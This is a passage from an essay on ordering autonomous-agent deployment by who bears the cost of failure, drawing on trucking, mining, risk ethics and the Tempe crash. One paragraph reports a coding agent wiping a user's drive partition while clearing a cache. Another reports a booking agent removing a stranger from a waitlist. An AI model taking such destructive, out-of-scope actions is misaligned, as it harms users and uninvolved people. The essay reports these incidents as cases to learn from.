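# Deploying autonomous AI agents in order of who bears the cost of failure

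## The proposal: start where operators bear the failures

Autonomous agents are machines and programs that choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless trucks, delivery drones and programs that run commands on a company's servers. All of them sometimes fail, and early versions presumably fail more often, so the order in which companies deploy them affects who gets hurt. Operator-first ordering is a proposal to deploy agents first where the people who chose to run them bear the consequences of failure, and only later where strangers do.

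Trucks with nobody in the cab already use Kodiak AI's driving system to haul fracking sand on private dirt roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region in West Texas and New Mexico. In *Kodiak AI and Atlas*, Don Burnette, who founded and runs Kodiak AI, describes light traffic, the occasional cow and average speeds under 20 miles per hour. If a truck slides into a ditch there, its owner bears the loss of the truck and some sand.

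On Interstate 45, the 219-mile freight route between Dallas and Houston, a truck that drifts out of its lane can hit people who have no connection to Kodiak. The truck itself is close to the same as the one in the oilfield, since Kodiak used its highway trucks for the first empty-cab run there, Burnette said in FleetOwner's *Trucking's 'driverless era' revs up* (2024). But on the interstate, a safety observer still rode along in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), and the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the driverless highway debut as yet to come.

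### Who pays when an agent fails

The operator is the company or person that decides to run the agent and profits from it. In the oilfield deployment, the operator is Atlas Energy Solutions, which owns and operates the trucks, while Kodiak supplies the technology for a fee (Tech Brew, *What's next for AV trucking company Kodiak after its first commercial deployment*). *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for software. The "vendor" hosts the language model, the "operator" builds and deploys the agent, and the "victim" is anyone who experiences or observes the harm.

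A question about consent needs three narrower terms than "victim", which covers both a mine's own mechanic and a passing cyclist. A worker is someone employed near or with the agent who did not decide to deploy it. A customer depends on the operator's service and may not know that an agent is involved. A bystander has no dealings with the operator but is close enough to be harmed when something goes wrong; the term in aviation rules is "uninvolved person".

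A hypothetical accident shows how the cost of a failure is divided. A driverless sand truck rolls through an unloading bay, injures a mechanic and stops across a county road, where a passing pickup hits it.

| Party | Loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Truck and load | $250,000 |
| Worker | The mechanic's broken leg | $100,000 |
| Customer | A well idle for a day | $50,000 |
| Bystander | Critical injury to the pickup's driver | $1,000,000 |

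Only the last figure is based on data. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, put the average economic cost of a critically injured survivor at $979,000 in the study behind its *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*. The bystander bears about 71% of the $1.4 million total.

In operator-first ordering, the cost of failure means the harm to those first affected, regardless of who pays once insurance and liability law have moved the money around. NHTSA estimates that private insurers pay roughly 54% of all US crash costs, individual victims about 23%, and third parties about 14%, including motorists stuck in the resulting traffic, charities and health care providers. That 14% does not measure harm to bystanders, since many of the people counted as victims were strangers to whoever caused the crash.

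Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. The standard worry is that a company that will bear only a tenth of the cost of a crash has only a tenth of the incentive to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) extends the idea to software agents with the term "externality of action".

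With software, the outsider may not even know whom to blame. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's web service. The service's owner sees the traffic but can't trace it to the account behind the agent, and so doesn't know whom to bill.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 publicly documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They define agents broadly, including chatbots whose user sees every reply, but in 242 of the incidents the system took the lead and acted on its own between check-ins. They conclude that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. In one case, an agent exploring a booking system for its user removed another member from a waitlist and could not put them back. That member had no relationship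 with the agent, its user or the request. The incidents show that a program, like a truck, can harm a stranger, but they can't show how often this happens because the collection includes only failures that somebody reported.

### The seven premises

Spelled out, the case for starting with operators needs all of the following.

1. Risk to people who agreed to it is easier to justify than the same risk to people who did not.
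2. The people exposed in the first settings have in fact agreed. This has to hold for workers as well as owners, since a mine's shareholders do not stand next to its trucks.
3. Someone can measure the exposure of everybody else before the agent starts work.
4. Harm stays with those who agreed. The word for this below is containment.
5. Experience gained in the first settings makes later public use safer: a good safety record in one place predicts safety in another, a property called carry-over.
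6. What happens in the first settings becomes known outside them, and public trust follows the record, whether the record is good or bad.
7. Keeping agents away from the public in the meantime costs the public less than it saves.

Consent and containment could be enough to justify using agents in mines and server rooms, but they would not be enough to extend that use to public streets. Experience from the mine would also have to carry over to the street, and the agents' record would have to reach the people who will share the street with them. The delay also has to be justified, because a truck that would drive more safely than a person helps no one while it stays off the highway.

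Parts of this argument have been published, mostly by truck developers. Burnette told Axios (2024) that the Permian's private roads and slow speeds can serve as a proving ground before public highways, and his own post on the Atlas deal calls the road network an "ideal sandbox". Waabi's *From Closed Course to Public Roads* describes running trucks with no human on board on a closed course before doing so on public roads. Both companies are describing how experience in an easier setting carries over to public roads. Neither bases its case on who has consented to the risk, and both would have commercial reasons to start somewhere easy even if every motorist had accepted that risk.

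The technology also doesn't require anyone to follow this order. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, reported that a rival, Aurora Innovation, had agreed to haul the same cargo in the same basin with 30 trucks on public roads and highways.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a more general argument for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy that can learn about a new technology's risks while many sectors decide whether to adopt it. In their model, the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. Unregulated firms adopt inefficiently when they do not bear all the social damage, and a uniform rule for every sector helps but generally cannot fix the problem. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively propose a tax on machine learning together with restrictions on its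 use in particular sectors. This supports treating settings differently according to how much of the damage falls outside the firm. The externality argument alone does not settle whether the people harmed had agreed to the risk.

The closest precedent comes from philosophy. van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described: early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear it is too entrenched to change. Van de Poel's answer is to treat the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, and to hold it to standards adapted from the ethics of experiments on people. He worked through the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule, and drew up 16 conditions. Several would fit straight into operator-first ordering:

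- contain risks as far as reasonably possible;
- scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more;
- inform the people exposed and let them withdraw;
- distribute hazards and benefits fairly.

He takes a different approach to consent. He doubts that individual informed consent can govern new technology, for three reasons. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected. Asking each of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to society. The information a rational person would want may also not exist yet. He asks instead for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, with safeguards for the individuals exposed.

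Starting with operators partly meets this objection. A mine can list everyone who enters the site, so it can identify the people exposed, and a worker who refuses can in principle move to another post without vetoing the whole project. The missing information is a harder problem, because nobody can tell the first haul-truck mechanics how a new system will fail. Finding that out is one reason for deploying it there. Van de Poel's conditions also apply to each experiment on its own. Under them, a company should start small and limit the damage, but they don't specify whether it should start in an oilfield, a hospital corridor or a quiet suburb.

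None of these works states the whole argument. The seven premises are a reconstruction from parts supplied by companies, economists and van de Poel, any of whom might reject some of it.

### Other ways to set the order

Most existing schemes for staging AI ask a different question, and the answers can conflict.

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the severity of their threat to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and leaves most of the rest nearly unregulated. An ordering by severity alone would deploy a knee-high delivery robot first and a mining truck that weighs hundreds of tonnes last. Operator-first ordering may well reverse them, because the truck works behind a fence while the robot works among pedestrians.

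Deployments could also be ordered by reversibility. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it acts and halt it or call in a person when something looks wrong. As Wang and colleagues describe the scheme, monitoring increases when an action has higher stakes or is harder to undo. This ordering, too, differs from one based on who bears the cost. Google's Antigravity coding agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, and attempts at recovery largely failed. The loss fell on the person who had set the agent to work. By contrast, the web service swamped by a stranger's price monitor recovers when the monitor stops, but its owner never agreed to the risk. A cautious company would want both tests, because reversibility limits how bad a mistake can get but has no bearing on whose mistake it was.

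Another criterion for deployment is the machine's ability. *When human beings are like drunk robots* argues that selling driverless vehicles is unethical as long as they are no safer than human drivers, and that the law should forbid people to drive once the vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. This test takes bystanders into account, but it only determines when the machine is good enough, and some of the evidence for that has to come from driving somewhere. Under operator-first ordering, that evidence would be collected on the lease road.

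A similar approach to the ability test is to start with agents that have little autonomy, with a person involved at every step. Past incidents give this approach only modest support. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy. Greater autonomy changed the form a failure took, and in some high-autonomy cases the harm reached people who had never used the agent.

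### Share or amount?

To rank settings by who bears the failures, one needs a number. The bystander share is the part of the expected cost of failure that falls on bystanders, as a fraction of the whole:

bystander share = expected cost to bystanders ÷ expected cost to everyone

"Expected" means weighted by probability. In the sand-truck failure above, the bystander bore 71% of the cost because the pickup happened to be there. If a vehicle is in the way in only one such failure in fifty, the expected cost of a failure is $420,000, of which bystanders bear $20,000, or about 5%. The share therefore depends on where the truck operates as well as on the truck itself.

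The next two settings are also invented, with harm in arbitrary units per year. A mine run by autonomous machines has an expected harm of 100, of which bystanders bear 2%. A pavement delivery robot has an expected harm of 4, of which bystanders bear 90%.

| | Expected harm | Bystander share | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Pavement robot | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

The mine ranks first by both measures, but it is 45 times better by share and less than twice as good by amount. If a second mine like the first opens, the two together put 4 units on outsiders, which is more than the robot does, while their share stays at 2%.

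The argument for following the bystander share is about incentives. Suppose a precaution reduces everyone's harm in the same proportion, and suppose, generously, that workers' and customers' losses all come back to the operator through wages, compensation and lost contracts. If the bystander share is s, the operator would have borne a fraction 1 − s of any harm it prevents, so it will spend a dollar on safety only if that dollar prevents at least 1/(1 − s) dollars of harm. That threshold is $1.02 for the mine and $10 for the robot, so the robot's operator would turn down a one-dollar fix that prevents nine dollars of injuries. A low share is a sign that a regulator can leave much of the safety work to the operator's self-interest. Liability law can lower the threshold by making the operator pay for bystanders' losses.

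However, using the share of harm that outsiders bear as a rule for granting permission has a serious defect, because it rewards injuring miners, which the proposal's defenders cannot want. In the mine example, outsiders bear 2 of the 100 units of harm, or 2%. If the mine becomes more dangerous for its workers and total harm rises to 200 while outsiders still bear 2, the share improves to 1%, even though outsiders are no safer. If the mine protects its workers better and total harm falls to 20, the share worsens to 10%, even though outsiders are no worse off.

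The order of deployment should therefore follow the amount of harm to bystanders, with the share as a guide to how closely someone needs to watch the operator. Because the amount grows with the size of the fleet, a fair comparison needs a common unit, such as harm per tonne moved or per delivery made, and tonnes of ore are hard to equate with parcels. The amount also doesn't show how severe or concentrated the harm is. The robot's 3.6 could be many minor injuries across a city, and the mine's 2 could be a small chance of burying one village, which van de Poel's conditions on large-scale harm and fair distribution would treat very differently. Estimation error can also change the order. In the invented example, the mine goes first because its figure is 1.6 units lower, but an estimate of the harm to outsiders that is off by a factor of two, which would be good for a machine with no operating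 history, is enough to put the robot first.

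## Consent: why risk to bystanders is judged differently

Operator-first ordering ranks deployments by the harm they do to bystanders, and it treats that harm differently because bystanders haven't consented to the risk. A broken leg hurts a mine's mechanic as much as it hurts a passing cyclist, but the mechanic knew about the autonomous trucks when he took the job, while the cyclist never agreed to be put at risk by them.

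Almost everyone agrees that consent makes a risk easier to justify, but there is much less agreement about what this implies for people who have not consented. Forbidding every risk to them would end driving, but allowing any risk whose total benefits are large enough would give no weight to their lack of consent.

### What counts as agreeing to a risk

The standard conditions for valid consent come from medicine. In 1947, after trying Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, judges at Nuremberg issued a code that makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. As Millar and Heppner (2023) recount in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, subjects must be legally able to consent, free to choose, and knowledgeable enough to make an informed decision. The code also lets them withdraw from the experiment. People therefore validly consent to a risk from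 a machine only if they are informed about the risk, have a real alternative to bearing it, and can withdraw.

Someone who volunteers to ride in a prototype driverless taxi can learn about the car's record from the company, take a bus instead, or get out at the next corner. A pedestrian who crosses in front of the same taxi may not know that it is a prototype, and can avoid or withdraw from the risk only by staying off the street.

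In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars Google was testing there. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes one couple whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit. The wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to join the "beta test", a trial of unfinished software on real users.

In *Prototype Ethics*, a dissertation on testing technology outside the laboratory, Mollen (2025) concludes that testers cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering such tests. One obstacle, raised by van de Poel, is identifying everyone affected. Another is the difficulty of withdrawing, since the residents of an experimental smart home, for example, would have to move out.

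Valid consent does not make every risk acceptable. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* defends limits on what researchers may do even to competent adults who have agreed. By the same reasoning, a mining company could not excuse a lethal site by showing that its workers had signed consent forms.

### Why nobody can ask everybody

The simplest way to protect bystanders would be to give each person a right against any risk imposed without their consent, but then many ordinary activities would need the permission of everyone they put at risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Under the simple rule, anyone making toast would need the neighbour's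 permission. Driving is far more dangerous, and a single trip can expose hundreds of strangers, any of whom could veto it. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, likewise warns that an unqualified right of this kind would drastically restrict people's freedom to act.

One repair is to have the right cover only risks above a threshold. In one of Smith's two cases against this, the threshold is one in 500,000. A man has 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of a shot is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, yet anyone watching would be entitled to stop him.

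Smith's other case, which he takes from David McCarthy, concerns how many people share the risk. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the limit on risk to any one person is set between those two figures, the landowner may use the river but not the pond, even though using the river has almost a two-in-three chance of harming somebody. A large fleet of autonomous agents resembles the river case, because each pedestrian in a city may face a negligible chance of injury while the fleet is almost certain to injure someone within the year.

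A threshold also needs a number, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive one, and a limit that ignores an activity's benefits is implausible anyway. Holm (2016) concludes in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that without an adequate account of the threshold, paralysis seems fatal to the idea of a right against risk imposition.

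McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, but that others may infringe it when their reasons are good enough. Smith replies that this makes rights too weak, because wanting toast instead of bread would then be enough to outweigh a right.

Smith's own approach distinguishes a risk's probability from its normalcy, meaning how far things would have to depart from their normal course for the harm to happen. If the man with the revolver kills the sleeper, bad luck with the cylinder is enough to explain the death. For toast to kill a neighbour, several things would have to go wrong. For vehicles, this distinction separates two cases that probability alone may not. A driverless car that reliably brakes for people, and could hit one only after several independent faults, is like the toaster. A prototype that regularly misreads pedestrians is more like the revolver, even if it runs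 on streets so empty that a death is no more probable.

### Compensation, justification and fair exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why people may not do whatever they like to others as long as they pay for the damage. One of his answers is that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and then pay full compensation, everyone would live in fear of it, and people whose arms were never broken would receive nothing for that fear. Money also cannot compensate the dead. Nozick therefore lets a community ban activities that are dangerous enough, provided it compensates the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, a community that stops a person with epilepsy from driving might owe that person some money towards taxis.

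Nozick argued that people who are barred from driving because of the risk to others may be owed compensation, but people who are barred from playing Russian roulette on strangers are not, because only driving is a normal and important part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster. This objection helps the developers of driverless trucks, because it means that a risk is not wrong merely because it is new. Holm considers a broader duty to compensate people for every infringement of their right against risk, under which a driver would owe something to everyone on the route, and finds that it runs into serious practical problems.

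In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon starts from what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong, he argues, if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so a million small conveniences do not add up to outweigh one death. Taken literally, this seems to rule out air travel, which is bound to kill someone eventually and gives no passenger a benefit as large as that person's loss. Scanlon avoided this conclusion by letting the probability of harm determine how much care people must take.

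Some later contractualists, including Johann Frick, judge a principle from each person's position before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose a delivery fleet gives each of a million residents an extra one-in-a-million chance of death per year. If we judge by outcomes, the operator has to justify the fleet to about one person killed each year. On the forward-looking view, it has to justify the fleet to a million people with a very small complaint each. Cheap deliveries may be enough to justify the risk to those who order them, but not to a resident who never orders anything. The poisoned river is also a problem for the forward-looking view, because nobody downstream has more than a tiny complaint.

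Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, offers something closer to a substitute for consent. As Maheshwari and Nyholm describe his view, a drunk driver wrongs even the people he misses, because everyone on the road is entitled to expect drivers to keep risk within limits that others could reasonably accept. Pedestrians have not agreed to each passing car, but they can rely on a standard that covers every car. A developer testing a prototype does not yet know whether it meets that standard.

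Sven Ove Hansson treats risk as something people exchange. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he starts from a right not to be put at risk and argues that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Two motorists endanger each other, but both benefit from being free to drive. A truck with no one on board makes the exchange unequal, because a collision could kill a family in the next lane while the truck's owner risks only property.

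Even when an autonomous vehicle carries people, the exchange of risk can be unequal. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey considers a period in which wealthier people ride in autonomous cars and poorer people still drive. In one of his cases, a bus has strayed into the path of an autonomous car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the edge with 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A car programmed always to favour the manufacturer's customers would stay in its lane, and Berkey argues that fairness rules out such programming. He thinks no firm may be the first to sell cars programmed this way, but once one has done so, its rivals are probably permitted to follow.

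Maheshwari and Nyholm think that all of these approaches give too little attention to power. On their view, the couple in Chandler had a complaint even though their son was unhurt, because a company could decide how safe their street would be and they had no way to resist or contest the decision. They call this domination, a term from republican political theory for living at the mercy of someone else. A licensing body that residents could petition, and that could revoke a permit, would check the company's power without requiring each resident's consent. The democratic approval that van de Poel calls for would also be a collective check.

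### Starr's factor of a thousand

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how differently people treat risks they choose and risks imposed on them. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure from voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing, and from involuntary ones such as electricity generation, then compared these with estimates of the benefits in dollars. Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks with the same benefit. He also found that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

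A regulator cannot simply allow volunteers a thousand times the risk it allows bystanders. Starr measured what people had put up with, and someone living beside a power station in the 1960s may have had no means of objecting. When Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked his figures in 1975, they also found that the results depended heavily on how one handled the data.

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The volunteers wanted stricter standards for involuntary hazards, and also for hazards that were unfamiliar, hard to control or potentially catastrophic. Because involuntary hazards often have these features too, Slovic and his colleagues later suggested that much of the apparent aversion to involuntary risk is really aversion to the features themselves. If so, some of the public's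 resistance to driverless trucks should fade as the trucks become familiar. Familiarity would make the trucks easier to introduce, but it wouldn't mean that the people beside them had consented.

### The dispute over bystanders in medical research

Medicine has strict consent rules, but its researchers still disagree about how to treat risk to bystanders. In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who could then infect others. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US standards set no specific limit on the risk to nonparticipants and do not require their consent. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders. If they are equals, the natural step is to give everyone the study endangers the same protections as participants.

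In some studies of possible HIV cures, participants stop taking their medication so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* presents a case in which a participant's sexual partner contracted HIV. Researchers do not normally warn partners, and doing so can conflict with the participant's right to confidentiality. The participant may have some hope of remission, but the partner would not benefit directly.

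Volunteers in a Zika challenge study proposed in 2016 might have spread the virus through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes, and the US National Institutes of Health put the study on hold. The bioethicist Seema Shah said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for such risks, because the boards that review research are responsible only for its subjects. Shah and seven co-authors proposed that funding agencies look out for two kinds of study: those with substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and those with contentious risk and very uncertain social value. A panel of outside reviewers would then publish an opinion on whether the study should go ahead and with what precautions.

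SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that existing research review boards identify risks to people outside a study and try to reduce them, but only where the risk is greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. Boards may tell the people exposed, or decide that telling them is impracticable. The committee does not recommend requiring their consent.

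Alec Walen argues that bystanders' equal standing with research subjects does not give them an equal claim to be asked for consent. In *Using, Risking, and Consent* (2020), he says that researchers use their subjects to get the study's results but do not use bystanders at all. Researchers lose data if a volunteer drops out of a vaccine trial, but they lose nothing if the volunteer's neighbour moves away, and the trial becomes a little safer. Using someone for other people's benefit normally requires that person's permission, whereas putting someone at risk as a side effect more often does not. *Risky research and bystander consent* (2020) is more tentative and finds no quick way to dismiss the idea that bystanders have strong rights against researchers.

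Walen's distinction fits the sand trucks in the Permian Basin, whose developer doesn't need passersby. It is harder to apply to a test on city streets. A company tests a prototype downtown because the car has to learn to deal with pedestrians. Without them the test would lose much of its purpose, which makes them more like research subjects. SACHRP took a similar view in 2016 of trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, and recommended that people exposed to the treatment count as subjects even if they supply no data. Once the car is a finished product that merely drives past people, Walen's argument applies again. On this reasoning, consent matters most in the early tests, when the risk is also likely to be highest.

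Even if researchers may endanger bystanders without their consent, the risk needs a limit. A "Near Zero" standard requires researchers to reduce it to almost nothing. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how to do this with rigorous biosafety and by isolating volunteers while they are contagious. These precautions leave bystanders with little risk to consent to, but they place a considerable burden on the volunteers. The standard would also block valuable studies for which no such precautions exist, and it is stricter than what society requires of clinic staff when they drive to work.

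An "Ordinary Life" standard allows any risk no greater than those people run every day, which is close to SACHRP's cutoff for review. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* objects that comparing research with other risky activities does not explain why the risks of those activities are permissible. People's ordinary lives also differ, so someone who lives beside a dangerous road could get less protection. And a limit for each person does not account for how many people are exposed, which is the mistake in the river case.

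Official guidance has not settled on either standard. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* reviews the main texts and finds that some barely consider bystanders while others protect them more than participants.

### Three principles for testing in public

Millar and Heppner carry the medical rules over to robots and AI. They apply them to any "safety-critical" technology, meaning one whose use poses significant risks to physical or mental wellbeing, whether or not it malfunctions. The term covers social media algorithms as well as driving software. Nobody would release a vaccine and test its safety afterwards, they argue, but companies regularly test safety-critical machines on an unsuspecting public. They propose three minimum requirements:

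- **Informed consent.** Testers tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care.** Testers leave proven safeguards in place, just as doctors may not withhold an effective treatment in order to try a new one.
- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers report harm publicly, so that people can judge the risk and a test can stop once harm passes an agreed level.

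Consent could work for the owner of a car with experimental driving software, or for the roughly 689,000 Facebook users whose news feeds researchers altered to see whether moods spread. It does little for someone crossing the road. Developers could post signs warning that prototypes operate nearby, but a pedestrian who has to get to work would still be unable to opt out. The other two principles protect that pedestrian without requiring anyone's permission, so they are more useful to bystanders than the principle that medical ethics puts first.

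### Spaceflight: a signature for passengers, a number for everyone else

US law on commercial spaceflight treats passengers differently from bystanders. Before a passenger flies, the operator must explain in writing the risks and the safety record of that type of vehicle, and must state that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The passenger then consents in writing. Congress has largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of the people on board until January 2028, though the FAA can still act in some cases, such as after a death or serious injury.

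People on the ground sign no consent form, and the FAA sets numerical limits on the risk to them. Under its launch licensing rule, Part 450, the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The risk to any individual member of the public may not exceed one in a million. Personnel at neighbouring launch sites have a looser individual limit of one in 100,000.

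Two of the 135 Space Shuttle flights killed their crews, a rate of about 1.5%. The Shuttle belonged to the government and flew outside these rules, but a passenger could lawfully agree to fly on a commercial craft just as dangerous, accepting about 15,000 times the risk that the rule permits for someone on the ground.

Having two limits for the public also covers the case of Smith's chemical dumper. The individual limit protects the neighbour beside the pond, and the collective limit protects the million people along the river. But both limits apply to each launch separately. If every launch were exactly at the collective limit, 200 launches a year would cause one casualty every 50 years on average, and 2,000 would cause one every five years, even though each launch complied.

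The operator must also carry insurance or show that it can pay outsiders' claims up to a set amount. The law therefore relies on consent for passengers, and on a risk limit and some prospect of compensation for everyone else. Its weak point is the estimate of expected casualties, which comes from a model because a new rocket has little or no record. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Aviation authorities face the same problem with drones, which they also regulate partly through numerical limits.

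### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian killed by a car that was driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whom Uber employed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

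| Party | Exposed to injury | Had agreed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, the operator | No | Yes | Settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum; not prosecuted |
| Vasquez, a worker | Yes | Through a job | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' probation |
| Herzberg, a bystander | Yes | No | Killed |

Uber had the most control over the test and was the only party at no risk of injury. It settled within two weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Nozick's point about compensation applies here because the money could go only to Herzberg's relatives.

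The car was a Volvo with its own collision detection and emergency braking. Uber had switched these off while its software was in control, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Millar and Heppner treat this as a plain breach of the standard of care. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its system switched on, and the NTSB reported that the car avoided Herzberg in 17. Uber could not have obtained Herzberg's consent in advance, but it could have left Volvo's system on without involving her.

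Democratic approval would not have been enough. Arizona's elected governor had publicly invited Uber to test there, so the company could point to a form of public authority. But the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. No one had to show beforehand that the risk to pedestrians was below a set figure. Uber could hardly have shown this, because its cars had driven about three million miles by then, while US traffic as a whole produced about one death per 90 million miles.

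The Tempe crash supports a limited form of the first premise. Vasquez and Uber's managers had at least some say in whether to take part, and Herzberg had none, so she was owed stricter protection. The theories differ on what to call that protection, but most lead to a limit on the risk, a duty of care, and compensation if things go wrong. No workable theory gives each bystander a veto.

How strict the limit should be is still an open question, as is how much a worker's agreement counts when the worker could lose the job for refusing. The premise also doesn't determine the order of deployment. If a company could show that its trucks already met the bystander limit on Interstate 45, concerns about consent would not require it to start in an oilfield.

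## Mining: have the workers consented?

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks in open pits for more than ten years, which makes this the oldest large use of autonomous vehicles. The trucks work on private land, where nearly everyone they could hit is there to do a job. The company that bought the trucks has accepted the risk, but the second premise of operator-first ordering also requires the agreement of the people who work around the trucks.

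*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The total had grown by 39% in a year, and a forecast cited in the paper had it passing 1,800 by the end of 2025. The paper lists far fewer automated mining sites in China than in Australia, but its list relies on public reports up to 2022, so it is a poor guide to how many trucks Chinese mines run now.

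### How a driverless mine works

A controller in a control room sends a truck to an excavator for loading, then to a crusher or a waste dump to tip its load. The truck follows lanes on a surveyed digital map of the mine. Before the truck moves, the control system gives it sole use of the next stretch of lane, so two driverless trucks should never have permission to be in the same place.

People still work in the pit. Water carts damp down the dust, graders and bulldozers clear spilled rock, and supervisors and technicians drive light vehicles. A screen in each manned vehicle shows each truck's position and the path it is about to take. The control system also tracks the manned vehicles, and a truck brakes if one gets in its way. A vehicle without tracking equipment needs an escort, because the truck can detect it only with its own laser and radar sensors.

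*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to keep driverless and manned vehicles apart where possible and to control who enters the autonomous area. It also says the machines should shut down to a safe condition if part of the system fails, so a truck that loses its wireless connection stops. A worker who has to inspect a loading area can lock the trucks out of it from a light vehicle.

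Much of this depends on workers noticing things that the trucks cannot detect. At one mine the trucks could not sense a wet road, so someone had to see the mud and have the speed limit lowered on that stretch. Trucks also backed into rock that was missing from the map because nobody had surveyed it. Each controller looks after about 25 trucks, and one calls the work "relentless" in Todd Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), which compares incident records with workers' accounts.

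### Why the safety figures differ

Three figures often given for the safety of driverless haulage all come from one mine, BHP's Jimblebar in Western Australia. They are 11% fewer incidents per hour, an incident rate down by more than 90%, and 75% fewer collisions.

The first is from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*. They searched the mine's incident database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was switching from driven to driverless trucks. Of 1,223 reports, 998 involved a haul truck, 566 with a driver and 432 without. Driven trucks had 968 incidents per million hours of driving, and driverless trucks had 866.

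The second figure, the one Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite, comes from the same study. It compares the incident rate across the whole site, driven and driverless trucks together, in the first and last years. The rate fell 91%, from 589 incidents per million hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018. In between, it rose to 858, then came down to 724 and 540, so after three years of conversion it was only 8% below where it had started. Pascoe and colleagues attribute much of the fall to taking drivers out of the trucks, but that doesn't explain why nearly all of it came in the final year.

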